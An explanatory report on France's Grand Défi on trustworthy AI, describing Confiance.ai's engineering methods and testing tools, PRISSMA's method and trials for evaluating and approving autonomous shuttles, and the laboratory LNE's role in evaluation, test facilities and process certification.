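# Confiance.ai, LNE and AFNOR in France's Grand Défi on trustworthy AI

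## The three pillars and where LNE fits

The Grand Défi on trustworthy AI was a French state programme to make AI dependable enough for cars, aircraft, factories and hospitals, and to give engineers a way to prove it. Its full title was "Securing, certifying and making reliable systems based on artificial intelligence". A *Grand Défi* (grand challenge) is a public investment programme for breakthrough technology. France launched five from 2018 on. PRISSMA's *AI Grand Challenges* lists the other four, which concern medical diagnosis, energy storage, cybersecurity and biomedicines.

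The programme had three parts, which its organisers called pillars. Confiance.ai, a consortium of companies and research institutes, developed methods and software for building AI into critical systems, meaning systems whose failure could seriously harm people or property. PRISSMA, a project with about twenty partners, worked on how to test and approve AI for specific applications, beginning with autonomous mobility. AFNOR, the French standards body, led the work on standards. The Laboratoire national de métrologie et d'essais (LNE), the national measurement and testing laboratory, is often named alongside these three. It worked in two of the pillars and had a looser connection to the third, but was not a pillar itself.

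The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the government office in charge of state investment programmes, ran the Grand Défi, with Julien Chiaroni as director. The money came from the Programme d'investissements d'avenir, a series of state investment funds, and the recovery plan France Relance, according to *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA* (2024), a report that the AI industry association Hub France IA wrote with AFNOR. The programme's total cost is harder to establish. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the state auditors at the Cour des comptes, gives 390 million euros planned and 114 million committed for the economic side of France's first AI strategy (2018–2022). But that budget line combines all the Grands Défis with a separate scheme of AI contests, and the auditors found the bookkeeping for the period generally patchy.

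### Chiaroni's argument

The reasoning behind the programme is clearest in Chiaroni's article *Vers la confiance, voire la certification, des systèmes à base d'intelligence artificielle* ("Towards trust in, and even certification of, AI-based systems", March 2021). It starts from deep learning, in which a model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. As a result, the user generally doesn't know how the model works, and the designer doesn't know how to guarantee that it works properly. An error in a film recommendation does little harm, but one in an autonomous car, a diagnostic aid or the control system of a plant can injure or kill. Chiaroni mentions that altered inputs had fooled Tesla's automated guidance, for example into driving against the traffic.

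The government also made a commercial argument for the programme. The Ministère de l'Économie's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2021), the press kit for the second phase of the national strategy, estimates private investment in AI projects across nine key industries worldwide at 80 billion euros for 2021, including 52 billion for applications that needed trust. The figures come from an interim report by the consultancy EY, and such estimates deserve some suspicion, but they help explain why an investment office ran the programme rather than a safety regulator.

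For Chiaroni, the whole AI system has to be trustworthy. That system combines data and knowledge, one or more algorithms, and the electronics on which the algorithms run. It also has a context of use, which can change during the product's life. Someone who examined only the algorithm would miss problems elsewhere in the system. A pedestrian detector that does very well in the laboratory may still fail in a vehicle because the training images contained little rain, because engineers had to shrink the model to fit the onboard chip, or because the operator has moved the vehicle to a different route.

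From there the argument runs in three steps.

1. **Design the system safely.** Engineers have to rework their existing methods for data, for algorithms and for whole systems, and tie them together from end to end. The aim is to collect as much evidence as possible during design, which reduces the amount of testing needed at the end.
2. **Evaluate it.** Since the system learned statistically, evaluators have to ask whether the data represent the conditions of use and cover them. They also have to choose the right metrics and find a way to run enough tests. Chiaroni expects simulation to do much of this work, which raises a further problem: somebody has to qualify the simulator, for instance by comparing its results with those of real trials.
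3. **Create the standards against which to certify it.** General principles such as "robustness" or "absence of bias" don't settle anything until someone can show that a particular system respects them. Certification is for the applications that require it, and Chiaroni doesn't propose it for everything.

The pillars map onto these steps directly: Confiance.ai took design, PRISSMA took evaluation and AFNOR took standards.

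The steps don't follow a strict order, though. Design evidence reduces testing only if the assessor accepts it, which requires an agreed rule from step three. Evaluators also need requirements from step three to test against. But people can't write sensible robustness requirements until the engineers in steps one and two have learned what they can measure. So if the argument is right, three teams working in sequence, or in parallel with little contact, would each lack something that another team had.

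### Standard, test, assessment, certificate

People often use these words interchangeably. To see how they differ, suppose a town wants a driverless shuttle between its station and its hospital.

A *standard* is an agreed document that sets requirements or methods. For example, it might require a shuttle to stop for a pedestrian in at least 999 of 1,000 trials, in both rain and sunshine, and specify the dummy, the speed and the counting method. A *test* is a measurement, such as driving the shuttle at the dummy 1,000 times and counting 997 stops. *Conformity assessment* determines whether the shuttle meets the standard by comparing the test result, the design records and any other evidence the standard requires with its requirements. Either the shuttle's maker or an outside body can carry out the assessment.

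If an outside body assesses the shuttle and finds that it meets the requirements, that body can issue a *certificate*, which is a third party's written attestation. If the maker does the assessment, it can only issue its own declaration. Either way, a public authority must still approve the vehicle, or the transport system it belongs to, before the shuttle can go on the road. This step is called *homologation*.

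(A certificate can also concern a way of working. LNE certifies the processes by which companies develop AI, and a certificate of that kind attests to the company's method, with no direct measurement of how often a given shuttle stops.)

Standards are normally voluntary, but the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives some of them legal weight. The European Commission asks the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards that spell out the Act's requirements. Hub France IA lists the ten subjects of the 2023 request, which range from risk management and data quality to human oversight, robustness and conformity assessment. A standard becomes a *harmonised standard* once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows it then gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming the system meets the legal requirements the standard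 covers.

A provider may still show conformity another way, but must then make its case without agreed criteria. Hub France IA therefore expects the standards to become requirements in practice, and urges French companies to help write them. The standards committee's members decide which tests and thresholds define the "robustness" that the law requires.

The same report has independent assessors, known as notified bodies, examining every high-risk system before it reaches the market. That is too sweeping. The association's later leaflet, Hub France IA's *L'évaluation de conformité selon l'AI Act*, gives a more accurate picture. For many of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, essential public services and critical infrastructure, providers can assess their own systems and issue a declaration. Biometric systems need a notified body unless the provider has applied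 harmonised standards or "common specifications", in which case self-assessment becomes possible there too. High-risk AI in products that EU product law already covers follows the procedure in that law. (The shuttle is closer to this last group, since vehicles have approval rules of their own.)

So a harmonised standard can affect who assesses a system as well as what they check. This matters for a programme with "certifying" in its title, because providers that assess themselves receive no certificate. The evaluation methods must then be reliable even when the company using them built the system and wants to sell it.

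### Was LNE a pillar?

PRISSMA's website lists Confiance.ai as the first pillar, PRISSMA as the second, and the "normative environment" for certification as the third. Chiaroni's slides on the programme also describe PRISSMA as the second pillar. LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2021* also describes Confiance.ai as the first pillar, but calls PRISSMA "one of the three pillars" without giving it a number.

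LNE's report on its own year is probably the best evidence that it did not have a pillar, because the laboratory had every reason to mention one. Instead, LNE reports that it led three of PRISSMA's eight work packages, on a general evaluation protocol, the role of simulation and trials in controlled environments. It also joined Confiance.ai in 2021. The Ministère de l'Économie mentions the laboratory as a contributor to Confiance.ai, alongside the aerospace research centre ONERA.

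Other descriptions of the programme are looser, which may be the source of the confusion. The trade publication ActuIA gives the three pillars as "research, applications and standardization", with the last entrusted to AFNOR. The Confiance.ai white paper, *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems* (2024), published under the direction of Michel Morvan, describes Confiance.ai as the technological pillar and says the other two deal with standardisation and "application evaluation". The middle pillar in ActuIA's list was therefore about evaluating AI in its application, but leaving out "evaluation" makes it sound like a programme for deploying AI.

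Hub France IA announces three parts but describes only two, a "technological and applied" one under Confiance.ai and a normative one under AFNOR, and leaves out evaluation. The ministry's press kit has a box headed "Grand défi 'Confiance.ai'", which makes the first pillar look like the entire programme, although the text below the heading does call it the technological pillar. Anyone who relied on these two documents would know Confiance.ai and AFNOR by name but would have no name for the evaluation pillar. They might assume it was LNE, which is a public testing laboratory. That is a guess about how the mistake arises, but none of these official and semi-official texts names LNE as a pillar.

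LNE was also involved in standardisation. Its *Certification of processes for AI* mentions the laboratory's seat on AFNOR's commission on artificial intelligence. LNE had also begun writing its own certification standard. ActuIA reports that it set up a working group for this with several large industrial companies in October 2020 and held a public consultation that ran until 21 May 2021. According to ATEE (2025), a publication of a French energy association, the state gave AFNOR its mandate under the Grand Défi that same month. LNE wanted a set of requirements against which it could certify companies, while AFNOR was to organise the French contribution to national, European and international standards. Still, companies probably found it hard to tell that spring which document would matter.

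LNE has since gained an official national role in AI evaluation. The Cour des comptes lists it as one of the four members of Inesia, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, alongside the cybersecurity agency Anssi, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a state centre of digital expertise. Inesia was created in 2025 and is not part of the Grand Défi.

### The coordination planned at the start

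The organisers did plan some links between the pillars. The technology and standardisation teams were tasked with deriving a standards roadmap from the existing research roadmap, so that AFNOR's priorities would start from problems the engineers were working on. The evaluation team only hoped to share a use case with Confiance.ai. This would have been a very direct test of Chiaroni's argument, because it would have let one team try its test methods on a system that the other knew from the inside.

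The ministry, PRISSMA and LNE all describe the pillars without mentioning a joint steering committee. The pillars clearly shared the SGPI and, within it, Chiaroni's post as director. That may have been enough for a programme of this size, since one director in contact with everybody can do more than a committee that meets twice a year, but it made the connection between the pillars depend heavily on one office.

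The national AI strategy, to which the Grand Défi belonged, had its own committees. An interministerial steering committee brought together the SGPI, nine ministries and several public bodies. From October 2021 a strategic committee also met, which included the funding agencies of the research ministry and the investment programme. The Cour des comptes criticises how this worked. It counts more than twenty bodies directly involved in steering or carrying out the strategy's first phase, in roles that were not always defined, and it found that officials had gradually stopped tracking the indicators of progress. The auditors direct these criticisms at the strategy as a whole and don't single out the Grand Défi. But if the three pillars had diverged, these committees would probably have had difficulty noticing.

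## Confiance.ai: tools and methods for building critical systems

Confiance.ai had the largest budget of any technological research programme in France's AI strategy. The consortium's launch announcement, *Programme « Confiance.ai »* (2021), lists a budget of 45 million euros for 2021 to 2024. In it, Jean-Baptiste Djebbari, then minister for transport, puts the state's share at 30 million. The thirteen founders were nine companies (Air Liquide, Airbus, Atos, Naval Group, Renault, Safran, Sopra Steria, Thales and Valeo), the public research bodies CEA and Inria, and two technological research institutes, IRT Saint Exupéry and IRT SystemX. IRT SystemX set up and led the programme, and the number of partners eventually grew to about fifty.

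The announcement also mentions more than 300 full-time equivalents at Saclay and Toulouse. Over four years, 45 million euros comes to about 37,500 euros per person-year, which is too little to employ an engineer in France. Either not all 300 worked on the programme throughout, or the companies bore costs that the budget leaves out.

*No Trust without regulation!* (Terrier, 2023) describes the problem the programme had to solve. François Terrier directs programmes at CEA-List, CEA's institute for digital systems, so this is a partner's view. In a conventional program, engineers can trace any value back to the requirement that produced it, and safety engineering in aerospace, rail and nuclear power relies on this. With a neural network they generally can't, because developers arrive at its settings by experiment and nobody has specified the expected function precisely. Confiance.ai therefore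 had to find other evidence that a safety engineer would accept.

### The method, from specification to service

A paper from the programme's first year, *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues, 2022), describes an early version of the method. Suppose, for example, that a carmaker wants a camera system to inspect the welds on car bodies.

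The engineers begin with what the whole inspection station must do. From this they derive requirements for the learned component, with numerical tolerances wherever possible. They also define the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. For the welds, it might list the types of joint, the range of lighting and the amount of dirt on the lens that the system must handle.

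The engineers then turn this domain into a specification for the data. They collect examples across the range of each condition, including rare combinations of conditions. Without this specification, a team could gather a million images and still have none of a cracked weld under poor light. The data matter more than in ordinary software testing because they partly replace the detailed requirements. The model learns what a bad weld is from the labelled examples, so a wrong label acts like a wrong requirement. Finally, the engineers split the data into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the model's settings and a test set for the final assessment.

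After choosing and training a model, developers install it on the hardware it will run on. This can alter its behaviour, so they have to show that any property they verified beforehand still holds.

According to the paper, evaluators must first decide what they want to prove through testing, because accuracy, robustness and explainability need different methods. The test data must cover all the relevant operating conditions, and so many factors can influence a learned model that a valid demonstration may require millions of samples in the worst case. The usual solution is to narrow the operational design domain. A carmaker that installs fixed lamps, for example, has far fewer lighting conditions to test.

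The results go into an *assurance case*, an argument, backed by evidence, that the system will work as intended for a particular use in a particular environment. Once the system is in service, the engineers monitor it because its inputs can change suddenly. For example, a new steel supplier might change the look of every weld, and the team would then have to go back to an earlier step.

Mattioli and colleagues also recommend that certification standards require properties of the finished model and leave the choice of model and training technique to the developer. How thoroughly the developer must demonstrate a property would depend on the safety analysis, and a model for which that analysis sets no such requirement could stay a black box. This rule is usable but contains no thresholds, so a standards committee would still have to decide how much of the domain the tests must cover and how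 many failures to allow.

### Scoring trustworthiness

The programme also tried to break "trustworthiness" down into properties that an evaluator can check. Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, sort these attributes into four groups: technical properties such as accuracy and safety, interaction with people, ethics, and "trust intermediaries" such as audit and certification. A year later, Awadid, Amokrane-Ferka and colleagues, in *AI Systems Trustworthiness Assessment*, give six main attributes:

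- quality of data, information and knowledge
- dependability
- operability (how well the system works in production)
- robustness
- explainability and interpretability
- human control

Each of these divides into smaller attributes, down to ones that have a metric or a definite form of proof. Under data quality, for instance, completeness is the share of data items that aren't missing, so a dataset with 50 gaps in 1,000 items scores 0.95. Awadid and colleagues point out that this evaluation requires a clear operational design domain, and that many AI prototypes lack one. Some developers define the domain as whatever the training data cover, so they can't discover that the data left something out.

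The evaluator then converts every metric to a scale from 0 to 1 and, in the hardest step, combines the results into an overall score. If one component scores 1.0 for accuracy and 0.2 for robustness, and another scores 0.6 for both, equal weights give each an average of 0.6, although few safety engineers would consider them equally good. Mattioli and colleagues therefore suggest the *Choquet integral*, which weights combinations of attributes as well as single ones. If either attribute alone has a weight of 0.3 and the two together have a weight of 1, the uneven component scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the balanced one still scores 0.6.

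The weights reflect the preferences of whoever sets them, and this step was still unfinished in 2023. According to the same paper, trustworthiness can't be "measured" in the strict sense, because measurement compares a physical property with a reference quantity of the same kind.

In a later competition on weld inspection, more than a thousand submissions raised the best overall trust score from 30 to 85, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The industrial sponsor chooses the attributes and metrics in these competitions, so the rise shows progress on that sponsor's problem, and a score of 85 elsewhere could mean something quite different.

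### The catalogue, and AIMOS in detail

In March 2024 the partners opened their method and software catalogue to outsiders. IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024) lists nine functional sets: end-to-end engineering, the data lifecycle, the lifecycle of models and components, component evaluation, component rollout, management of the system in operation, robustness, explainability, and uncertainty quantification. The European Trustworthy AI Association counts more than 130 methodological guidelines and 50 tools produced by the programme.

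DQM calculates how well a dataset represents and covers its intended domain, DebiAI helps developers find biases in their data, and TADkit detects anomalies in time series. The tools differ in maturity. According to a brochure by IRT SystemX, TADkit has reached technology readiness level 3, which is an experimental proof of concept on the usual nine-level scale.

AIMOS, which CEA-List developed under the programme, is a good example of what such a tool can establish. An ordinary test compares a model's answer with the correct one, so somebody has to label every test image. AIMOS uses *metamorphic testing*, which compares two answers from the same model. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the answer, then checks whether the answer changes accordingly. If $t$ is the change to the input and $s$ the corresponding change to the answer, the model $f$ should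 satisfy

$$f(t(x)) = s(f(x)).$$

For a photograph of a weld, $t$ might be a slight blur. This should not change the verdict, so $s$ does nothing. CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* describes such a trial on Renault's rear-axle welds. The team generated images with varying focus and exposure, and ranked several AI models by how stable their verdicts were.

Airbus supplied the other test case, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that uses 45 neural networks. If another aircraft approaches from the mirror-image angle, the network should recommend the mirror-image manoeuvre, so here $s$ swaps left and right. Forty-two of the networks were more than 95% stable, and the other three were 60% to 70% stable.

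*CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti et al., 2022) breaks down the results of an AIMOS test on ACAS Xu by the system's previous advice. The average agreement ranges from 89.7% after "clear of conflict" to 99.8% after "right". Averages like these can hide a bad network. If eight networks agree 99% of the time and a ninth only 65%, the average is still above 95%, so an evaluator should ask for each network's result.

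When a network fails such a test, at least one of its two answers must be wrong, provided that the symmetry ought to hold. A pass proves much less, because both answers can be wrong together. For example, a model that classified every weld as sound would be stable under blur. The result also covers only the inputs and disturbances that the testers tried, and somebody had to decide how much blur was acceptable. AIMOS measures how robust AI models are to certain disturbances, so CEA-List overstates its case when it writes that the tool "ensures that AI models are robust to disturbances".

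Formal verification can close part of this gap. It aims to prove that *every* input that meets some condition produces an output with the required property. CAISAR, another CEA-List tool, passes such problems to several specialised solvers. Terrier explains that formal verification suits ACAS Xu, where engineers can state the requirements mathematically, although the computation quickly becomes very large. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a good weld in a photograph, so a proof can establish that the verdict on a weld stays the same under every disturbance of a defined kind, but not that the verdict is correct.

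### Industrial use cases

Air Liquide's case has the clearest numbers. The company counts bottles outdoors using cameras and an AI model trained mostly on images taken on sunny days, and the count was less accurate at night and in rain. The NeuralDE library removes raindrops and snowflakes from the images and makes night scenes look like day, so the existing model can handle them without retraining. IRT SystemX reports that this halved the counting error at night and brought precision above 98%, and that Air Liquide uses the library in production. The brochure doesn't give the size of the test. A wrong bottle count is unlikely to injure anyone, so the programme's best-documented deployment is not the kind of critical system the programme set out to address.

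Renault's weld inspection is closer to that aim. The company had already established that an AI system could inspect the welds, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it, especially for critical welds. The partners applied their tools for robustness, explainability and monitoring, and IRT SystemX calls this the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. Renault planned to add AIMOS to its quality control. But according to the page for the later competition, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, a human operator still performs the inspection for legal reasons.

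For Thales, the partners worked on detecting objects in aerial images. They improved the training data with synthetic images and characterised the model's performance, but IRT SystemX gives no figures and describes the work as initial steps. CEA has a stronger result from the offshore industry. Terrier reports that formal methods established the safe operating domain and the robustness to realistic disturbances of an AI system that detects ruptured anchor lines on Technip Energies platforms.

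### What LNE contributed

LNE contributed at least to the programme's thinking about evaluation. Agnès Delaborde is second author of the 2022 engineering paper and third author of the 2023 paper on scoring. Both papers list her affiliations as LNE and IRT SystemX, so her work can't be credited to the laboratory alone. Neither paper shows who wrote which part, though one would expect the remark about strict measurement from a metrology laboratory.

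LNE's annual report for 2021 also says that twenty components were evaluated within the programme that year, but does not name the evaluator. According to *Towards the engineering of trustworthy AI applications for critical systems*, the partners spent the first year surveying the state of the art and existing tools. The twenty components were probably part of that survey, and neither document suggests that LNE tested them alone.

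### Generative AI and the view from outside

Confiance.ai began before ChatGPT, and its final white paper acknowledges that the programme did not address generative AI as a subject. The partners used generative models as tools, for example to produce images, and had one use case on language. But the catalogue had no complete method for putting a large language model into a critical system.

The think tank Institut Montaigne noticed this gap while the programme was still running. Its *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* (2023) counts the Grand Défi among France's strengths in systems and software engineering for safety, but recommends a separate project on safe general-purpose AI with a budget of 100 million euros, more than twice that of Confiance.ai. The think tank was judging research policy and did not test the tools. All the use-case results above come from the partners or from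 organisations that grew out of the programme.

### After September 2024

The programme ended in September 2024, according to ActuIA. The partners had planned a foundation to look after the results. This became the European Trustworthy AI Association, a non-profit that they created in Brussels in September 2025. Air Liquide, IRT SystemX, Naval Group, Safran, Sopra Steria and Thales had led a year of preparation with support from the state investment plan France 2030. Airbus, Renault and Valeo were not among these six, but Airbus is still active in the field through its subsidiary Airbus Protect, which sells tools for regulatory compliance.

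By November 2025 the European Trustworthy AI Association had about 30 open-source releases and more than 30 members, including research laboratories in Germany, Norway, Greece and Canada. It maintains the tools, trains engineers and helps its members apply the method. Its summary doesn't include the number of users or of systems in service, so it is hard to tell how widely the tools are used outside the companies that funded them. Thales, one of the founders, has continued the work. In January 2026 it published its own end-to-end lifecycle for trustworthy AI engineering, which cites Confiance.ai as pioneering work (Thales, 2026).

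In June, IRT SystemX's *Industrial and responsible AI* (2026) announced CSIA ("Trust in AI Systems"), a new project on generative and hybrid AI with six industrial and three academic partners. Hybrid AI combines learned models with physical models or explicit rules. The partners plan about ten use cases, including a chatbot for querying historical flight data and a system that proposes routes for ships. They plan to use the results to extend the association's catalogue. The project is due to run for 48 months, until about the middle of 2030.

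## PRISSMA and LNE: testing and certifying AI systems

PRISSMA, the evaluation pillar, ran from April 2021 to April 2024. Its partners, according to LNE, included Université Gustave Eiffel, the vehicle-testing company UTAC, the Paris transport operator RATP and Cerema, a public agency for transport and planning. Valeo, CEA, Inria, IRT SystemX and LNE took part in both PRISSMA and Confiance.ai. The Innovation and Industry Fund, a state fund for breakthrough technology, co-financed the project. PRISSMA reports about 120 million euros from this fund for the Grands Défis but does not give its own share.

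The partners chose two use cases, passenger shuttles and delivery robots, which they called droids. According to PRISSMA's *The project*, shuttles already had an approval strategy to build on, while the robots needed a new one.

LNE's three work packages covered most of the testing done off public roads. LNE had to write a generic protocol for functional evaluation, which checks how well a system does its job. It also had to decide how much of the approval could rest on simulation, work out how to certify the quality of simulated tests, and choose the tests for tracks and test benches. The other five packages, described in PRISSMA's *Work Packages*, covered open-road tests, cybersecurity and connectivity, audit, maintenance, and coordination with regulators.

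### One shuttle, from route map to repairs

The project's white paper, *Evaluer et homologuer des systèmes de mobilité automatisés et autonomes* (Arbaretier, Bohn and colleagues, 2024), sets out the method. French law treats a driverless shuttle as part of an *automated road transport system*, which includes the vehicles, the remote supervision centre, any roadside equipment that safety depends on, a fixed route or zone, and rules for operation and maintenance. The vehicle first needs type approval under a 2022 EU regulation. Accredited outside bodies then give an opinion on the safety case for the whole system.

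Arbaretier and colleagues assume that training is finished, so the shuttle no longer learns on the road, and that someone has already validated its AI components. They also assume that the software is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same response. This makes the problem more manageable, but testers still have to repeat each test, because a camera never records quite the same image twice and the shuttle may brake for a dummy on one run but not on the next.

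In the earlier example of the shuttle between the station and the hospital, the maker states the operational design domain, and the operator describes the actual route in the same vocabulary. The vocabulary has six families of descriptors: physical infrastructure, the surrounding area, weather and light, traffic, digital infrastructure, and operating constraints such as speed. The operator then divides the route into sections that should each produce similar situations. If the route includes a steep ramp and the domain doesn't, the mismatch shows up before anyone runs a test.

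For each section, evaluators write scenarios at three levels of detail. In an example from the white paper, a vehicle turns right on a green light. A lorry gives way, but a cyclist hidden behind it rides on. This general situation is a *functional* scenario. A *logical* scenario adds ranges, such as a cyclist travelling at 5 to 20 km/h, and a *concrete* scenario has exact values, such as 12 km/h on a wet road. The evaluators also write down how the shuttle should behave and add cases that target known weaknesses of its AI.

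In this method, testers start on the track, because the simulator reproduces the track and must be checked against real measurements. They repeat manoeuvres while varying conditions that might cause a learned model to make errors, such as dirt on the camera or a pedestrian's appearance. They make some tests partly random, because a model could otherwise be overfitted to the official ones. Once they have shown that the simulator is accurate enough, they can use it to run large numbers of rare and dangerous scenarios.

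On the open road, with a safety driver on board, evaluators look for scenarios from their catalogue as they occur and compare the shuttle's behaviour with criteria from the EU regulation. Suppose the shuttle turns across the path of an oncoming car. Jonville, Maisonobe and colleagues, in *POC Implementation in Real Conditions*, give the criterion for the time to collision (TTC):

$$TTC \ge \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho$$

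Here $v$ is the oncoming car's speed, $\beta$ is the hardest braking its driver should need (3 m/s²) and $\rho$ is the driver's reaction time (1.5 seconds). The right-hand side is the time the car would take, at constant speed, to cover its stopping distance. At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), this is 2.3 + 1.5 = 3.8 seconds, so a shuttle that turns when the car is three seconds away fails.

The tests can't cover every situation on the road, and Arbaretier and colleagues consider an exact proof of safety illusory. They therefore add an audit of how the maker worked. Auditors ask who was responsible for the AI, how the engineers managed successive versions and why their process suits a learned component. *Evidence to Be Provided on the Development Process*, a separate deliverable by Marliere, Habib and colleagues, covers the evidence for this audit. One possible target for the whole safety case is to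 show that the shuttle is at least as safe as a human driver in an equivalent situation.

The last part of the method begins once the shuttle is in service. If it brakes too late for a hidden cyclist, engineers have to find the cause, correct the model and show that it still behaves properly wherever it did before (*non-regression*). Retraining a network on cyclists can change its response to a parked van, and engineers cannot tell whether it has by inspecting the new settings. Testing and approval can take six months to a year for each level of update, so operators have a strong reason to avoid revalidating the whole system when they correct one fault. According to the white paper, only partial solutions are in development.

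### What the trials tested

In 2021, LNE planned to finish with two proofs of concept, one on autonomous shuttles and one on delivery robots. The trials the partners ran were rather different. The first five in this table come from *Proofs-of-Concept Final Report* by Gruyer, Régnier and colleagues, and the last comes from Jonville and colleagues.

| Partners | System under test | Setting |
|---|---|---|
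| Université Gustave Eiffel, Spherea | Obstacle detection for a service that docks at bus stops | Digital model of the Satory track |
| Valeo | Decision and control software for a self-driving car | Simulated streets |
| UTAC, AVSimulation | openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system | Simulator, with track tests planned |
| Inria, Transpolis | Perception software on a Renault Zoé | Test track with virtual obstacles |
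| Cerema, LNE | A pedestrian detector in fog | Artificial fog and simulation |
| Valeo, Cerema, RATP | A robotaxi prototype and roadside cameras | Paris streets |

The white paper leaves out delivery robots because it covers only automated road transport systems, a legal category for carrying passengers. It lists a shuttle among the vehicles used in the simulation experiments, but the bus-stop trial, the closest to a shuttle service, used a Renault Zoé. The trial's AI detector ran only in simulation, and the final report still listed installing it in the real car as a next step.

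In that trial, the simulated car drove at up to 20 km/h, using one of two versions of YOLO, a widely used object detector. With the newer version, the perception success rate was 64% under a clear sky, 54% in moderate rain and 37% in dense fog. Yet the car crashed in the moderate rain and not in the fog, which supports Chiaroni's view that evaluators have to look at the whole system.

Valeo's simulation shows how much the results depend on the ranges chosen for testing. Its engineers combined six cyclist speeds with five starting distances, and six of the 30 concrete scenarios ended in a collision. Four of those collisions occurred at 8.5 metres, the shortest distance tested. Shorter distances may well be dangerous too, but the engineers did not test them. The simulator also gave the software the positions of surrounding objects without realistic sensor errors, so the trial covered decisions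 and control but not perception.

Inria inserted virtual road users into the data from a real car's lidar, a laser sensor that measures distances, so that it could stage near misses and collisions without endangering anybody. The team recorded 120 runs, 20 for each scenario, in about an hour of driving. The UTAC trial least resembled a driverless shuttle, because openpilot requires the driver to pay attention at all times. According to the final report, the link between openpilot and the simulator was still under development.

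LNE's trial with Cerema concerned the testing equipment itself. Regnier, Piperno and colleagues describe the protocol in *Second Controlled Environment Test Campaign as Part of the Global Homologation Process*. The partners ran a pedestrian detector in artificial fog on Cerema's weather platform and again in simulated fog, including in two environments of LNE's laboratory, LEIA. If the detector reacts differently to the two kinds of fog, a good result in the simulator is weak evidence that it will work on the road.

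In Paris, a Valeo prototype drove between the Austerlitz, Lyon and Bercy stations for nearly nine hours, about seven of them in automated mode. Staff searched the videos by hand for moments that matched 15 scenarios, and wrote up 35 events. They treated the car as a black box because they aimed to develop the method, not to judge Valeo's product. According to PRISSMA, the connectivity team's tests of vehicle and roadside communication units were likewise meant to try out the tests themselves. Time was short, and the Paris experiment only partly reached the dry-run phase.

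Jonville and colleagues also report on RATP's roadside cameras, meant to warn supervisors of trouble on the route. Over three weeks, 148 of 151 traffic-jam alarms and 28 of 29 crowd alarms were correct, but only 19 of 29 obstacle alarms were. These figures exclude any obstacles the cameras missed. The team also did not judge known errors, such as reflections on wet ground that set off an alarm at the same spot every rainy day, so the real rate of false alarms was probably higher.

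The team never managed to send the alerts to the car. Under French law, the vehicle, roadside equipment and supervision are approved as one system, but in Paris the partners could only evaluate them separately.

### The questions PRISSMA left open

Arbaretier and colleagues acknowledge that several obstacles still hinder validating a complete system in the near term, and they list applying the method to such a system as a future step. PRISSMA therefore delivered a detailed method that its partners had tried out in parts.

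One obstacle is that nobody knows how much testing is enough. The project did not settle what share of scenarios a shuttle must pass, or when evaluators may stop testing. Jonville and colleagues also ask who should decide this. Engineers can estimate how often a shuttle will fail, but it is up to regulators to decide how much failure the public should accept. Harmonised standards under the AI Act might have supplied some of the criteria, but none existed when the project ended.

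It is also hard to prove that the scenarios cover the route. If a logical scenario has ten parameters and evaluators try five values of each, they get 5¹⁰ concrete scenarios, or almost ten million. They can run only a fraction of these in a simulator and hardly any on a track, and they may have overlooked an eleventh parameter that matters. A shuttle could be partly protected by detecting that it has left its design domain, but the systems for this were still prototypes.

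Track tests are too few to support strong statistical conclusions. If a shuttle stops for the dummy in all 20 runs, and the runs are independent, a true failure rate of up to about 14% is compatible with that result at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 1% for that one scenario, testers would need about 300 runs without a failure.

Simulation is the obvious way to run more tests, but the white paper's most worrying finding is that some systems did exceptionally well in simulation and then failed in the real environment. It doesn't name the systems or report how often this happened. Many simulated successes can't make up for a small number of real ones until evaluators know how far to trust the simulator. One of LNE's work packages addressed this problem, but it was only partly solved when the project ended.

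The pillar also stayed within its first field. The white paper's proposals for further work all concern road vehicles, and PRISSMA's list of deliverables contains nothing on medicine or industry. The evaluation team had hoped to share a use case with Confiance.ai, but this apparently never happened. None of the trials above was joint, and Jonville and colleagues mention Confiance.ai only as a possible later source of AI-specific metrics.

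### LEIA, LNE's own laboratory

LNE was meanwhile building test facilities for AI in general, with money from outside the Grand Défi. The recovery plan France Relance gave it 390,000 euros for the second of LEIA's three environments. LNE puts this at nearly half the total investment that LEIA required, so the whole laboratory would have cost about 800,000 euros. The environments differ in how much of the test is real:

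- **LEIA 1, or Simulation,** is fully digital. Both the AI system and its surroundings exist only in software, so testers can run a great many scenarios.
- **LEIA 2, or Immersion,** puts a real camera or robot inside a simulated scene. Projectors cover a round screen 6 metres across and 4.2 metres high, and the scene responds to the movements of the robot's wheels, tracks or legs.
- **LEIA 3, or Action,** tests the real system in a physical space with movable sets.

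An assistance robot, for example, might go through thousands of virtual flats in the first environment, face a projected flat with people walking about in the second, and cross a real room in the third. The second, hybrid environment tests the actual camera and onboard computer, but the camera films a projected image, so LNE has to show that this doesn't affect the result. The fog trial with Cerema addressed a similar question.

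LNE had planned to complete Immersion in 2022. The laboratory's director reports in LNE's *Rapport d'activité 2023* that Immersion was complete, though LNE was still building LEIA as a whole.

### Certifying the process

LNE's voluntary certification of AI processes also began outside the Grand Défi, in 2021. Auditors examine how an organisation designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI systems, and compare its practice with LNE's own requirements. At a shuttle maker, they might ask how the engineers keep test data apart from training data, who may release a new version, and what the company does after an incident. PRISSMA's audit of the development process rests on the same idea, that good working methods provide additional evidence when tests can't cover everything.

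But a careful team can follow every procedure and still produce a model that misses cyclists in the rain, because the procedures can't guarantee that anyone thought of that case. One advantage of the certificate over a product test is that it covers how the company makes updates, whereas a test result applies only to the version tested on the track and may be out of date after the next update.

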